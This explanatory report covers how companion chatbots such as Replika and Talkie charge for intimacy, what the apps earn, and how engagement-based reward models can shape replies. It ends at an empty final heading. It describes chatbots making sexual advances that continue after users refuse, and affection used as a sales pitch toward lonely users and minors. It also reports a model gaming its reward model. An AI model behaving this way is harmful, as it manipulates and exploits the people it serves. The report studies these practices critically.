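# Paywalled intimacy in companion chatbots: how it works, what it earns and what the evidence shows

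## How companion apps work and how they charge for intimacy

A companion chatbot is one that a company sells for an ongoing simulated relationship, such as friendship or romance, rather than for tasks. Examples include Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Paradot. Pricing is usually freemium, meaning that basic use is free and selected features cost money. In some apps, romance or sex is one of those paid features. The user starts an exchange for free, or sees a preview of it, and then learns that continuing requires payment. That point is an intimacy paywall, and the free preview before it, such as a blurred image or a suggestive message, is a teaser.

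### What the user sets up

A companion chatbot remembers last week's conversation, raises subjects unprompted and has no natural stopping point, whereas a session with a general assistant can end once it has answered a question. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a companion as a large language model (the kind of text-generating system that also runs general assistants) inside three layers: a written persona, a store of memories, and cues that make the output seem human, such as typing indicators, pauses and the occasional "um". The two categories overlap, since people also turn to ChatGPT for comfort and company. New York's statute defines companion chatbots by function, covering systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

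Users choose much of the persona themselves. According to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, Replika users can set features including their companion's skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, as well as its role as a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps as they stood in November 2025. Of these, Nomi had users describe their companion in free text, Paradot gave each character a job, a city, an age and a photo gallery, and HiWaifu mostly offered ready-made anime characters. Some plans also let users save particular memories and see which ones the chatbot draws on.

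Apps can charge for almost any of these choices. In Replika, the most relevant is the role, because users can have a friend for free but must pay for a romantic partner.

### The paywall in four steps

An intimacy paywall typically works like this:

1. Free conversation builds familiarity.
2. The chatbot makes a romantic or sexual advance, or the app shows a teaser.
3. A subscription screen blocks the continuation.
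4. After the first payment, further levels, images or renewals bring further charges.

Replika is a well-documented case. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017 as a supportive friend, and free accounts still offered that relationship in late 2022. Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, cites a 2023 study in which users became attached to the app in as little as two weeks. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes social media ads for Replika from late 2022 that promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". A company representative replied that one romance-themed ad had run for less than two weeks, but the magazine thought that was an understatement.

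The free chatbot friend sometimes made romantic or sexual advances. A reporter for Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023) used the app for about a month. While the account was still unpaid, the chatbot flirted aggressively and proposed romantic roleplay several times. Intimacy escalation is a chatbot's move toward greater affection or sexual content, either on its own initiative or beyond what the user sought. It also happened through pictures. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) uses an update log compiled by users to date the arrival of selfies from Replika avatars to about September 2022. In some of the app reviews studied in the paper, users describe receiving an unrequested blurred photo, recognizably sexual, and then an offer of the premium plan.

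Replika Pro, a $69.99-a-year plan, unlocked romantic relationships with flirting, sexting and erotic roleplay (sexual storytelling by text). Luka, Replika's developer, was fairly open about selling the relationship itself. It told an App Store reviewer that romantic roleplay had moved to Pro as "part of a change in relationship 'status'". Replika's help page for Pro, in a copy from August 2026, still lists "unblurred messages and photos" among the benefits. This is good evidence that some accounts receive blurred photos, but it doesn't show who started the exchange. In January 2025, three advocacy groups filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to Chow, the groups alleged that tapping a blurred "romantic" image opened a pop-up for the premium version, and that upgrade messages arrived at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

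Users may pay more than once. A yearly plan comes up for renewal, and Replika sold clothes and other items for the avatar separately. It has also offered a tier above Pro, called Ultra, for which it advertises saved memories and "elevated emotional intelligence and expression", so the company is charging for how well the companion remembers and how warmly it responds.

Replika has changed a good deal since 2022. Luka removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, though PC Gamer found soon afterwards that the app still quickly prompted new users to pay for romantic selfies. In 2026 the company released what Replika calls the first full rebuild in the platform's history. Replika's App Store listing from June 2026, which carries an 18+ rating, advertises "the AI to do life with" and emphasizes memory and check-ins rather than romance. Prices have changed too. *Replika AI Companion*, a directory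 entry checked on December 3, 2026 against Replika's own "AI girlfriend" page, lists $79.99 a year for the Plus plan and $89.99 for Max, after roughly 100 free messages. The message cap is an ordinary paywall that applies whatever the topic, although it may interrupt a romantic exchange.

### Four ways of charging

A subscription is a recurring fee for a bundle of features. It is the easiest charge to understand because the user can compare $70 a year with the price of other purchases.

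In-app currency makes that comparison harder. Users buy virtual coins or gems, or earn them by using the app, and spend them inside it. Replika's *Gems & Coins* explains that users earn coins by opening the app daily and by rising through levels, while gems are for sale and can be converted into coins. The shop sells clothing, furniture and personality traits. According to Replika's *How do Traits & Interests work*, a trait such as "Sassy" changes the tone of the chatbot's replies, and users get it with coins or gems rather than through conversation. Rauh and colleagues point out that such currencies obscure how much real money a user has spent and leave small balances in the account, which give the user a reason to come back.

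Relationship levels require users' time before their money. Linky, Paradot and Replika each keep a score of the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the score, and Rauh and colleagues found that new levels unlocked features such as increased "intimacy". Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* says that users earn points by chatting, with no daily limit. Levels involve a charge only if the app sells a faster way to reach them or if the features they unlock cost currency. But levels also give users a reason to keep using the app, and users who stay longer see more offers. App companies closely watch both engagement, which is how much people use a product, measured for example by messages or minutes, and retention, which is the share of users who are still active a set number of days after they first used it.

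Advertising brings in money from users who never subscribe. Rijo cites an estimate by the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% of companion app users pay for a subscription. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time a user opened a chat, and other firms now place ads inside chatbot conversations. An app funded by advertising gains from long conversations, so escalating intimacy could increase its revenue even without a paywall.

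### Chosen, unwanted and sales-driven intimacy

People often treat three things as one when they argue about these apps: sexual content that adults choose and pay for, advances that users did not want, and advances used to sell something. Whether a user wanted an advance is separate from whether it was used to sell something, because a user can welcome an advance that is also a sales pitch, and an unwanted advance can come without any offer.

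Many adults choose intimacy with companion chatbots. One Replika user told Vice they bought Pro purely for roleplay and sexting. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, a single woman in her 50s says that her Replika lets her "explore intimacy and romance in a safe space". A rape survivor told Vice that her Replika once used violent language without warning. After she had trained it to be kinder, she tried a gentle sexual roleplay, which gave her something she had never had with a person. She wanted such content to remain available, but not as the default.

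There is a reasonable case for letting adults buy intimacy from a chatbot. They know they are talking to software, no other person is involved who might be harmed, and adults already pay for erotic fiction and film. A company can also label the product plainly. In 2023 Replika's makers created a separate brand, Blush, for people who want a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*. Someone who installs an app like that, sees the price and pays it has little ground to complain of deception or pressure.

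The objection about minors still holds, because accurate labels do not keep a 15-year-old out. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, notes that Replika asks users for a date of birth but does not verify it. Apple will require an 18+ rating for apps with romantic or sexual companions by January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

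Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that Luka aimed its advertising at vulnerable people and designed Replika to induce emotional dependence. The charge of exploitation is stronger when a company first cultivates an attachment and then charges customers to keep it. Customers' loneliness cannot be the whole objection, because it also makes the service valuable to them.

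Unwanted advances raise a separate complaint of pressure, which applies even where nothing is for sale. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) describes Replika users, some of them underage, who thought of the chatbot as just a friend and reported that its advances continued after they refused. Namvarpour and colleagues found similar complaints from people who had chosen the friend or sibling role. Some had already paid for that role, which suggests that selling a first subscription was not the only cause. A language model may flirt because the conversations it was trained on included flirtation. A reward model, which is trained to score chatbot replies so that developers can select among them or train on the scores, may favor flirtatious replies because users tend to answer them. Users can't easily tell these causes apart.

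When a companion app uses advances to sell, it can deceive users, because a message that reads as affection or desire is meant to bring up a payment screen. How deceptive this is depends on what the user believes. In September 2025 the United States, on a referral from the FTC, sued the makers of Sendit, a messaging app for teenagers, alleging that they had tricked users into thinking that provocative messages came from their own contacts, when the company had often sent them. A Replika user, by contrast, knows that the message comes from an app, so any false belief must be about something else, such as what the hidden picture shows or whether the "affection" would have appeared without the offer.

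Sales-driven advances can also raise the other objections. An offer puts more pressure on a user in the middle of a charged exchange than on a settings page. After weeks of friendly talk, a lonely user may feel that declining means rejecting a companion. The paywall may keep minors without a bank card from the paid content, but they can still see the teaser, which has to be free to attract buyers.

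### Is a blurred image a dark pattern?

Rauh and colleagues take their definition of a dark pattern from a 2021 paper by Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer. Under this definition, a dark pattern is an interface that alters the user's choices or the flow of information in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, regardless of the designer's intent. Disregarding intent is useful here because outsiders rarely know why a chatbot flirted.

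*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) studied about 11,000 shopping websites and named five attributes that dark patterns may have: they can be asymmetric, covert, deceptive or restrictive, or they can hide information. These attributes can also help assess companion app designs, such as sending a free user an unrequested blurred image that leads to a subscription screen.

Hidden information is the easiest attribute to establish, because the price appears only after the tap. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps they studied disclosed a charge only after the user had taken steps to engage with a feature. The design is covert if the user takes the message for affection and does not recognize it as an advertisement. It is asymmetric if the subscribe button is large and the close button is a small cross, and restrictive if free users cannot turn such images off.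 Whether it is deceptive depends on the picture. Vice reported that one user had traced Replika's "spicy selfies" to a database of illustrations, indexed by pose and skin color, none of which showed a face. A customer who paid to see their own companion therefore received something close to a stock image, which the blur had hidden until they paid.

A blurred picture is not always a dark pattern. Mathur and colleagues exclude ordinary persuasion, such as showing several photographs of a product, because it does not subvert the buyer's decision. If an adult asks for a romantic photo and the app responds with a blurred preview, a visible price and an equally visible way to decline, that looks much more like ordinary persuasion. The welfare condition is harder to meet, because a screenshot can show that the price was hidden or that one button was more prominent than the other, but not that the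 buyer ended up worse off. Some people who paid $70 for Replika Pro were glad they had.

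## What app-store estimates and company accounts show about revenue

Most companies that make companion chatbots are private and publish no accounts, so public figures for what users spend are mainly estimates by analytics firms. MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the companion app Talkie, had to publish its accounts to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. These accounts are much better evidence than the estimates, and they show that Talkie earned more from advertisers than from its users.

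### Appfigures' estimates for 2025 and 2026

Appfigures, an analytics firm, estimated that users spent $162.8 million on 214 sexual and romantic companion apps in the first half of 2026. Zeta, a character-chat app from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, came first with $33 million, about a fifth of the total.

A year earlier, Appfigures had counted 337 companion apps and estimated spending on them at $82 million for the first half of 2025. Landes reports in *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* that the top tenth of those apps took 89% of the revenue. The $120 million is a forecast for all of 2025, and it looks low next to $82 million for six months. About 34 apps shared $73 million, while the other 300 or so shared $9 million, or roughly $30,000 each for the half-year. A sales tactic could therefore be common among companion apps and still bring in very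 little of the money.

Spending appears to have doubled in a year, but the two estimates cover different groups of apps. The 2025 estimate included apps offering friends and fantasy characters as well as lovers, while the 2026 estimate covered only sexual and romantic apps. The narrower scope in 2026 would imply even faster growth only if every app counted that year would also have met the 2025 definition, and whether a character-chat app such as Zeta meets such a definition is a matter of judgment.

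Estimates from a single firm over time are a better guide to growth. According to Digital Today, Sensor Tower, another analytics firm, estimated that in-app purchases in companion apps rose about 30% in the first quarter of 2026 from the quarter before. Companion apps grew faster than any other category of generative AI app, and Zeta led the revenue growth rankings. Sensor Tower also works from outside the companies, so its estimates may share some of Appfigures' errors, but both firms' figures suggest that Zeta was doing very well in early 2026.

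### How outsiders estimate an app's sales

Apple and Google know what each app sells through their stores, but publish only charts that rank apps by sales in each country. Analytics firms typically combine those charts with sales figures that some developers share, and fit a curve to estimate revenue from rank.

Suppose, for illustration, that the app in 10th place sells $100,000 a day and the app in 100th place sells $10,000. A simple curve through both points is sales = $1,000,000 ÷ rank, which gives $20,000 for the app in 50th place. Real models use far more data, but an app's figure is still inferred from its rank. Errors are likely to be worst for small apps, which seldom appear in the charts. A total for hundreds of apps should be more reliable than the figure for any one of them because some errors cancel out, unless the model overestimates or underestimates the whole category.

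Consumer spending is normally a gross figure, meaning what customers paid before the store took its commission. The net figure is what the developer receives. Apple and Google have usually charged 15% or 30%, so gross spending of $162.8 million would leave developers with between $114 million and $138 million.

MiniMax's *Financial Information*, a chapter of its listing document, provides company accounts to compare with the app-store estimates. In the first nine months of 2024, Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, were the company's only consumer products with any revenue. Users paid $3.63 million, and MiniMax paid $0.57 million of that, about 16%, in commissions to distribution platforms. MiniMax records those commissions as a cost, so its revenue figures are gross too.

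App-store estimates exclude payments made on websites, such as card subscriptions on a company's own site. This gap matters more for sexual chatbots than for most apps, because the most explicit services have good reason to sell where the stores' content rules don't apply. *100 gen ai Apps*, an early 2024 ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), placed three "uncensored" companion services (JanitorAI, SpicyChat and CrushOn) among the highest-ranked newcomers by web traffic. The ranking is old and doesn't measure revenue, but it shows that sexual chatbots had a large audience on the web. Appfigures' estimate of $162.8 million is therefore probably too low for the whole market, though store data can't show by how much.

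Consumer spending also leaves out advertising. For some apps that is a minor omission, but for Talkie it would be most of the revenue.

### What Talkie earned

MiniMax offers Talkie internationally and Xingye in China, and reports the two together in its listing document. It lists advertising, subscriptions and top-ups (purchases of in-app currency) separately.

| Talkie and Xingye | First nine months of 2024 | First nine months of 2025 |
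|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $9.90 million | $11.19 million |
| Subscriptions | $2.92 million | $6.60 million |
| Top-ups | $0.71 million | $0.96 million |
| Total revenue | $13.53 million | $18.75 million |
| Advertising share | 73% | 60% |
| Paying users | 0.49 million | 1.39 million |
| Average monthly users | 12.4 million | 20.1 million |
| User payments per paying user | $7.42 | $5.44 |

The last row shows revenue from subscriptions and top-ups divided by the number of paying users. MiniMax does the same calculation and rounds the results to $7 and $5.

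Advertising was still the largest source of revenue in 2025, but subscription revenue more than doubled and supplied about 70% of total revenue growth. User payments grew only because the number of paying users nearly tripled, as the average payment fell by more than a quarter.

Part of that fall may come from accounting. MiniMax spreads each subscription over its term, so someone who bought a one-year plan in September 2025 counts as a paying user for the period but adds only about a month of revenue. Cheaper plans or growth in poorer countries could also have lowered the average. Even so, $5.44 over nine months is far less than the $70 that Replika charged for a year of Pro. The typical paying Talkie user was not spending heavily on a relationship, although a small group could still have spent hundreds of dollars.

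Very few users paid anything. The two apps gained 51.0 million new users over the nine months (MiniMax counts devices, so some people appear more than once), so at most 2.7% of the devices that used the apps can have led to a payment. This is consistent with Deepsee.io's estimate that fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe. Dividing paying users by monthly users gives about 7%, which is too high because it compares everyone who paid at any point in the nine months with the users of an average month.

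Press reports from before MiniMax published its accounts were very inaccurate. KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom* cited a forecast that MiniMax would earn $70 million in 2024, and stated that Talkie relied mainly on subscriptions and in-app purchases. MiniMax earned $30.5 million that year, including $19.5 million from Talkie and Xingye. Three-quarters of the two apps' revenue came from advertising.

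A Talkie product manager also told the reporter that 80% of people who used the app for a week became paying users. Talkie and Xingye had 585,500 paying users in 2024, so at that rate only about 730,000 people could have used them for a week. The apps averaged 14.7 million monthly users that year. The claim can't be right unless the manager meant a very narrow group. Insiders' sales figures for companion apps deserve little weight until company accounts support them.

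The accounts also show how little a companion app can earn from each user. Talkie and Xingye brought in about 10 cents per monthly user per month in 2025, including 6 cents from advertising. MiniMax's consumer products, which also include the video generator Hailuo AI, kept 4.7% of their revenue after direct costs, mostly cloud computing. A year earlier, their direct costs exceeded their revenue. MiniMax also spent $84.9 million promoting its business in 2024, more than four times what Talkie and Xingye earned. Margins this low give a company a strong reason to get more revenue from each user, but they don't show which methods it chose.

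Later accounts no longer separate Talkie from other products. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives $53.1 million for all consumer products in 2025, up from $21.8 million in 2024. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives $42.6 million for the first half of 2026, double the figure for a year earlier. Both documents name Hailuo AI as a source of growth, so the totals don't show whether Talkie grew or shrank. If Talkie and Xingye kept up their 2025 pace, they earned about $12.5 million in the first half of 2026, or about 11% of MiniMax's revenue, compared with 64% in 2024.

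### A formula for revenue per user

A simple formula shows how a chatbot's behavior could affect these figures:

Revenue per user = (conversion rate × price × months retained) + (advertising revenue per minute × minutes)

The conversion rate is the share of users who subscribe. Price is the monthly fee, months retained is how long the average subscriber keeps paying, and minutes is the total time the average user spends in the app. Top-ups would need a separate term, but they were only 5% of Talkie's revenue.

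The numbers in this example are invented. Of an app's users, 3% subscribe at $10 a month and stay for four months. The average user spends 300 minutes in the app, and advertisers pay $1 per 1,000 minutes. Each of the next three rows raises one term by half, and the last row raises two.

| Invented example | Subscription income per user | Advertising income per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.20 | $0.30 | $1.50 |
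| Conversion rises from 3% to 4.5% | $1.80 | $0.30 | $2.10 |
| Months retained rise from 4 to 6 | $1.80 | $0.30 | $2.10 |
| Minutes rise from 300 to 450 | $1.20 | $0.45 | $1.65 |
| Conversion and months retained both rise | $2.70 | $0.30 | $3.00 |

Teasers affect the conversion rate, and if they bring in the extra subscribers in the second row, the app earns another $0.60 per user. Attachment affects how long subscribers stay, because someone who feels close to the companion may put off canceling. Those extra months are also worth $0.60. Long sessions raise advertising income. A chatbot that answers every goodbye with another question might add the 150 minutes in the fourth row, worth $0.15.

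Conversion and months retained multiply each other, so raising both adds $1.50, more than the combined $1.20 from raising each alone. An app that is good at building attachment keeps subscribers longer, so it has more to gain from sending teasers.

How much an app gains from more minutes of use or a higher conversion rate depends on where its revenue comes from. With Talkie's 2025 revenue mix, 10% more minutes of use would raise revenue by about 6% if advertisers kept paying the same rate per minute, while a 10% higher conversion rate would raise it by about 4%. With the 2024 mix, the gains would have been about 7% and 3%, so the advantage of more minutes was larger than in 2025.

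MiniMax attributes the growth of its advertising in 2024 partly to "an increasingly engaged user base". Yet advertising income per monthly user fell from about $0.80 to $0.56 between the two nine-month periods, so a larger audience does not guarantee more advertising income from each user. DatingNews cites a Sensor Tower finding that total time spent on companion apps across the industry more than doubled in the first half of 2026, though some of the increase may reflect more users.

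The formula leaves out costs, which can reverse the incentive. Every reply uses computing power, so a flat-fee subscriber who chats all night may cost the company more than they pay. In that case, the company gains from shorter conversations or from a message cap like the one on Replika's free plan.

Raising one term can also lower another. A pushy teaser may win one subscriber but drive away several free users and lose the advertising income they bring in. Employees told KrASIA that MiniMax had made Talkie more restrained on suggestive topics, at a time when it was worried about scrutiny in the United States. A product manager added a commercial reason, saying that people who come for such content typically don't stay long. If so, sexual content could raise conversion while shortening retention. But an investor in the same article called adult content the most profitable commercial model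 for AI. Neither the manager nor the investor gave figures to support their view.

Better memory, funnier replies and fewer crashes make people subscribe, stay and talk for longer, so a rise in any of these terms doesn't mean that a company manipulated anyone. Revenue figures don't show whether a subscriber enjoys the product or feels unable to leave.

### How much of the money was paid for intimacy

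The published figures don't make it possible to work out how much revenue comes from paywalled intimacy. Appfigures classifies whole apps rather than individual purchases, so the $162.8 million includes everything users bought inside the apps on its list. A Replika subscription brings in the same amount whether the buyer wanted a romantic partner or another feature in the bundle. Talkie users could also pay for a "gacha" system that gives them random character cards, as in many mobile games. One industry product manager described Talkie to KrASIA as "a companion game". Someone who buys cards to complete a collection may have no interest in romance.

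MiniMax's accounts set an upper limit on how much Talkie earned from payments for intimacy. Users paid $7.56 million in the first nine months of 2025, so such payments made up no more than 40% of the app's revenue, and possibly far less. Intimacy may also have earned money through advertising, but MiniMax doesn't break down its advertising income by type of conversation.

Usage figures don't show how much revenue comes from intimate content either. A MiniMax product manager told KrASIA that 80% of the users of Glow, Talkie's predecessor in China, had created borderline or explicit content. Even if accurate, that figure describes an earlier app and counts users rather than spending. Users may have created such content mostly for free and paid for something else, or a small number of paying customers may have wanted mainly that content.

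A company could measure the share directly by checking its records for the message or screen that came just before each purchase. It could also withhold teasers from a random group of users and compare their spending with everyone else's to see how much of the revenue depended on the teasers.

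## How engagement and revenue goals enter a chatbot's behavior

A company's goal of longer chats or more subscribers changes what its chatbot writes only if someone builds that goal into the product. The company can do this with user data that trains the model or selects its replies, written instructions to the model, or scripted sales messages that the app sends by itself. Training on user data is the best publicly documented of these methods because Chai Research and Meta have both published papers about it.

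### Three routes into the conversation

Developers fit a reward model to records of what people did after past replies, such as whether they wrote back. They then use the model's scores to select replies or to train the chatbot, without anyone having to mention romance at any stage.

A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message. In a companion app, it usually contains the persona, perhaps with an instruction to be flirtatious. Such instructions can change a model's behavior considerably. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found manipulative cues in 30.3% of a model's replies about public policy when researchers explicitly steered it toward manipulation, compared with 8.8% without the explicit steering. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues. A company could use the same method to make a companion promote its premium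 plan by adding one sentence to the system prompt.

A scripted sales message comes from ordinary software and need not involve the language model. For example, an app might send every free account a teaser after its 20th message. The teaser appears in the chat as if the character had sent it.

| Route | What a tester would expect to see | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Training or selection on user signals | The same tendency in many characters, worded differently each time, which shifts when the company releases a new model | The model may have picked up the habit from novels or web text before any user data reached it |
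| Persona or system prompt | Characters in one app behave differently, and editing a persona changes its behavior at once | The company may add hidden text to every character's prompt |
| Scripted sales message | Nearly identical words or pictures at the same message count, whatever the user types | A model can write the caption for a scripted picture |

Two easy tests would help show why a chatbot makes advances. In the first, a tester types nonsense. If a suggestive message still arrives on schedule, it is probably scripted. In the second, the tester sends the same messages to the same persona from a free account and a paid one. A reward model that scores only the conversation has no information about who pays, so if only the free account receives advances, the likely causes are a script, a different prompt or a different model for free users.

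A chatbot that sends an unrequested picture is not necessarily following a script. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to generate images without being asked. When Meta introduced this along with other improvements, its measure of how regularly people used the characters rose by 2.1%. The pictures were not blurred or for sale, but the result helps explain why a company might want its chatbot to send images unasked.

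Most users cannot run such tests, and their guesses about causes deserve little weight. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined how people explain excessive agreeableness in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many thought it was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. People cited training on human feedback as the main cause in only about 0.05% of the discussion. Both explanations can be true, because a company can decide to train for engagement without choosing any of the resulting habits.

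### Chai's 2023 method, step by step

Users of the Chai app chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made those characters more engaging. The paper is dated, since it used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), which is tiny by current standards. It is still an unusually clear account of the method.

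Chai first trained GPT-J further on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversational data had made the model bland. Chai then assembled 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply, and recorded how many messages the user sent afterwards. The researchers used this count in place of paid human ratings of the replies, which would have been slow and expensive to collect.

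A setting called K determines how many further user messages a reply needs before it counts as engaging. With K = 1, any answer from the user is enough. With K = 2, the user must write at least twice more. In a conversation of six turns, each a user message followed by a chatbot reply, the labels come out like this:

| Chatbot reply | User messages that followed | Label with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
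| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's formula gives reply 5 both labels, but the text explains that K = 2 treats the final two replies as unengaging.) The labels don't show why the user stopped, so replies 5 and 6 get a 0 even if the user left because their bus arrived.

Next, Chai trained a reward model on these labels. It used GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to estimate

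R = P(engaging | reply, history),

the probability that a reply will earn a 1, given the conversation so far. In practice "the conversation so far" meant its last 256 tokens, or word pieces, which is roughly 200 words. Doubling that window brought no further gain. This reward model therefore worked on the last few exchanges and had no view of a relationship that had developed over weeks.

The last step, best-of-N selection, happens while the user waits. The chatbot drafts N replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score. Suppose a user writes that work was exhausting, and N is 4. In this invented example, "Work can be stressful" scores 0.41, "That sounds tiring" 0.52, "What happened?" 0.66 and "Come here and let me take your mind off it" 0.74. The user sees only the last reply. This step does not change the chatbot's parameters.

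Raising N from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but each doubling of N also doubled the computing each conversation required. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter. They kept N at 4.

### What the live tests measured

Chai ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare their behavior. According to the abstract, the method made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The gains in the paper's tables are smaller than 70%. The largest from a reward model alone is about 51%, and a test that also replaced the chatbot reached 54%.

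The average also excludes conversations of more than 100 messages, which matter to anyone worried about compulsive use. Irvine and colleagues left them out because a few very long chats made the ordinary mean unstable. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000.

The retention figure comes from a 30-day test on new users. It compared three labels: whether the user kept talking, whether the user accepted the reply without requesting a new one, and whether both happened.

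| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model. If 10 of every 100 of those users were still active on day 30, a 30% increase would make it 13. Chai Research promoted the result on its blog as "directly improving user retention by over 30%".

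The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. A reply can hold someone's attention tonight without giving them a reason to return next month. People came back more when the app avoided replies they wanted to replace, so labels based on requests for a new reply seem more useful to a subscription business. That is mildly reassuring, because asking for a new reply at least suggests dissatisfaction, while people send another message for many reasons.

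### From selecting replies to training the model

Chai built on this method in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). For each reply, the app picked one of three smaller models at random, and each model used the 2023 selection step. Over 30 days, the mixture had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Lu, Liu and colleagues call retention the industry standard, but their main objective is engagement, measured as time spent per visiting user.

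Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, described a much faster process in an early 2025 Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*. Outside developers and Chai's own staff submit models, thousands of users compare their replies, and the company ranks the results. Beauchamp said that this had cut the wait for feedback from 30 days to about three hours, and that Chai tested at least 100 models a week. A three-hour test can't measure whether users return a month later, so Chai has to assume that quick preferences predict retention, though its own 2023 results show that one measure of engagement can be a poor predictor of another.

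Chai has also moved from filtering replies to changing the model that writes them. *CHAI AI the research lab has now trained a social LLM*, a June 2025 company press release carried by WFMJ, lists several training methods that use "real human preference signals" and credits them with improving day-30 retention. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* reports a tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and is adjusted to favor those that score well. The base model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as GPT-J. The same page links to a talk on models that Chai develops by "optimizing for user retention", largely the same target as in 2023.

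Meta's paper is the most detailed account from a large company. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model. Paid annotators judged which replies were more engaging, and their judgments supplied the main reward. The team also tried five signals from users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continuation and thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch raised engagement, and the best increased the amount of use among active users by 19.4%.

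Version 12 was the exception. The amount of use fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model preferred its replies to its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high win rate. The replies had also filled up with emojis. Training had raised the model's scores from the reward model without making its replies more appealing to people. Meta afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

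Some developers look for retention outside the conversation itself. In *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, Zhu reports that about 60% of the mobile users of Bside, a companion game from Zhu's own studio, returned the next day and about 25% after a week. The article puts typical mobile apps at 26% and 11–13%. Zhu contrasts Bside with most companion products, which start from conversation. The Bside figures are the studio's internal data from July 2026, but the game illustrates that a company can pursue retention without making its chatbot more affectionate.

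### Why the signal could favor sexual or needy replies

Chai's label is based on the number of messages. Erotic roleplay tends to unfold over many short messages, and a suggestive scene that stops halfway encourages the user to send another. If romantic chats run longer for any reason, their replies receive more 1s, and a reward model can learn that romance predicts continuation without any concept of sex or selling.

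Meta found a similar problem in its own data. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied so much between uses (romantic roleplay was one example) that a reward model could score replies by the type of conversation rather than by their quality. Nie and colleagues do not say whether romantic roleplay had a higher ratio than other uses. They report that their preference model gave longer conversations lower scores, so choosing training prompts by low average score would have overrepresented roleplay and romance fourfold. This suggests that such chats tend to be long.

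The label could reward neediness in a similar way. A kind person will answer "Are you angry with me?" even if the question annoys them, and the label is the same whether they reply out of guilt or delight. The label can even reward an advance that the user hated. If the user writes "stop" and then "I said stop", they have sent two more messages, so with K = 2 the advance counts as engaging.

Long conversations also count for more in the data. Chai's dataset has one entry for every chatbot reply, so a chat with 1,000 replies supplies a hundred times as many examples as a chat with ten. Unless the company corrects for this, its heaviest users have the most influence on what counts as engaging for everyone.

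Selecting the highest-scoring draft then amplifies whatever the reward model favors. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's drafts are flirtatious and the reward model always ranks those drafts first. With one draft per reply, 10% of replies are flirtatious. With four drafts, the share rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and with sixteen it reaches 81%. No real reward model ranks drafts so consistently by a single trait, but the example shows how selection can make an occasional behavior dominant without any change to the chatbot.

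Beauchamp came close to confirming part of this when he told Latent Space that people would be "shocked" by the correlation between users' preferences and "not family friendly content", and that he could make any model 20% funnier by training it to swear. His example was swearing, so the remark is weak evidence about sex. He also thought such gains might be superficial, and described using a safety filter as a check on them.

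Other incentives work in the opposite direction. Replies are labeled 0 when a user leaves in disgust, and Chai's other label also assigns a 0 when a user asks for a new reply. In a study published by Chai, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) tested models with different degrees of moderation on the app. They found that a moderate amount could raise retention, although heavy-handed moderation made the experience worse. That fits what a Talkie product manager told KrASIA about users who come for suggestive content.

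### What experiments on user feedback have found

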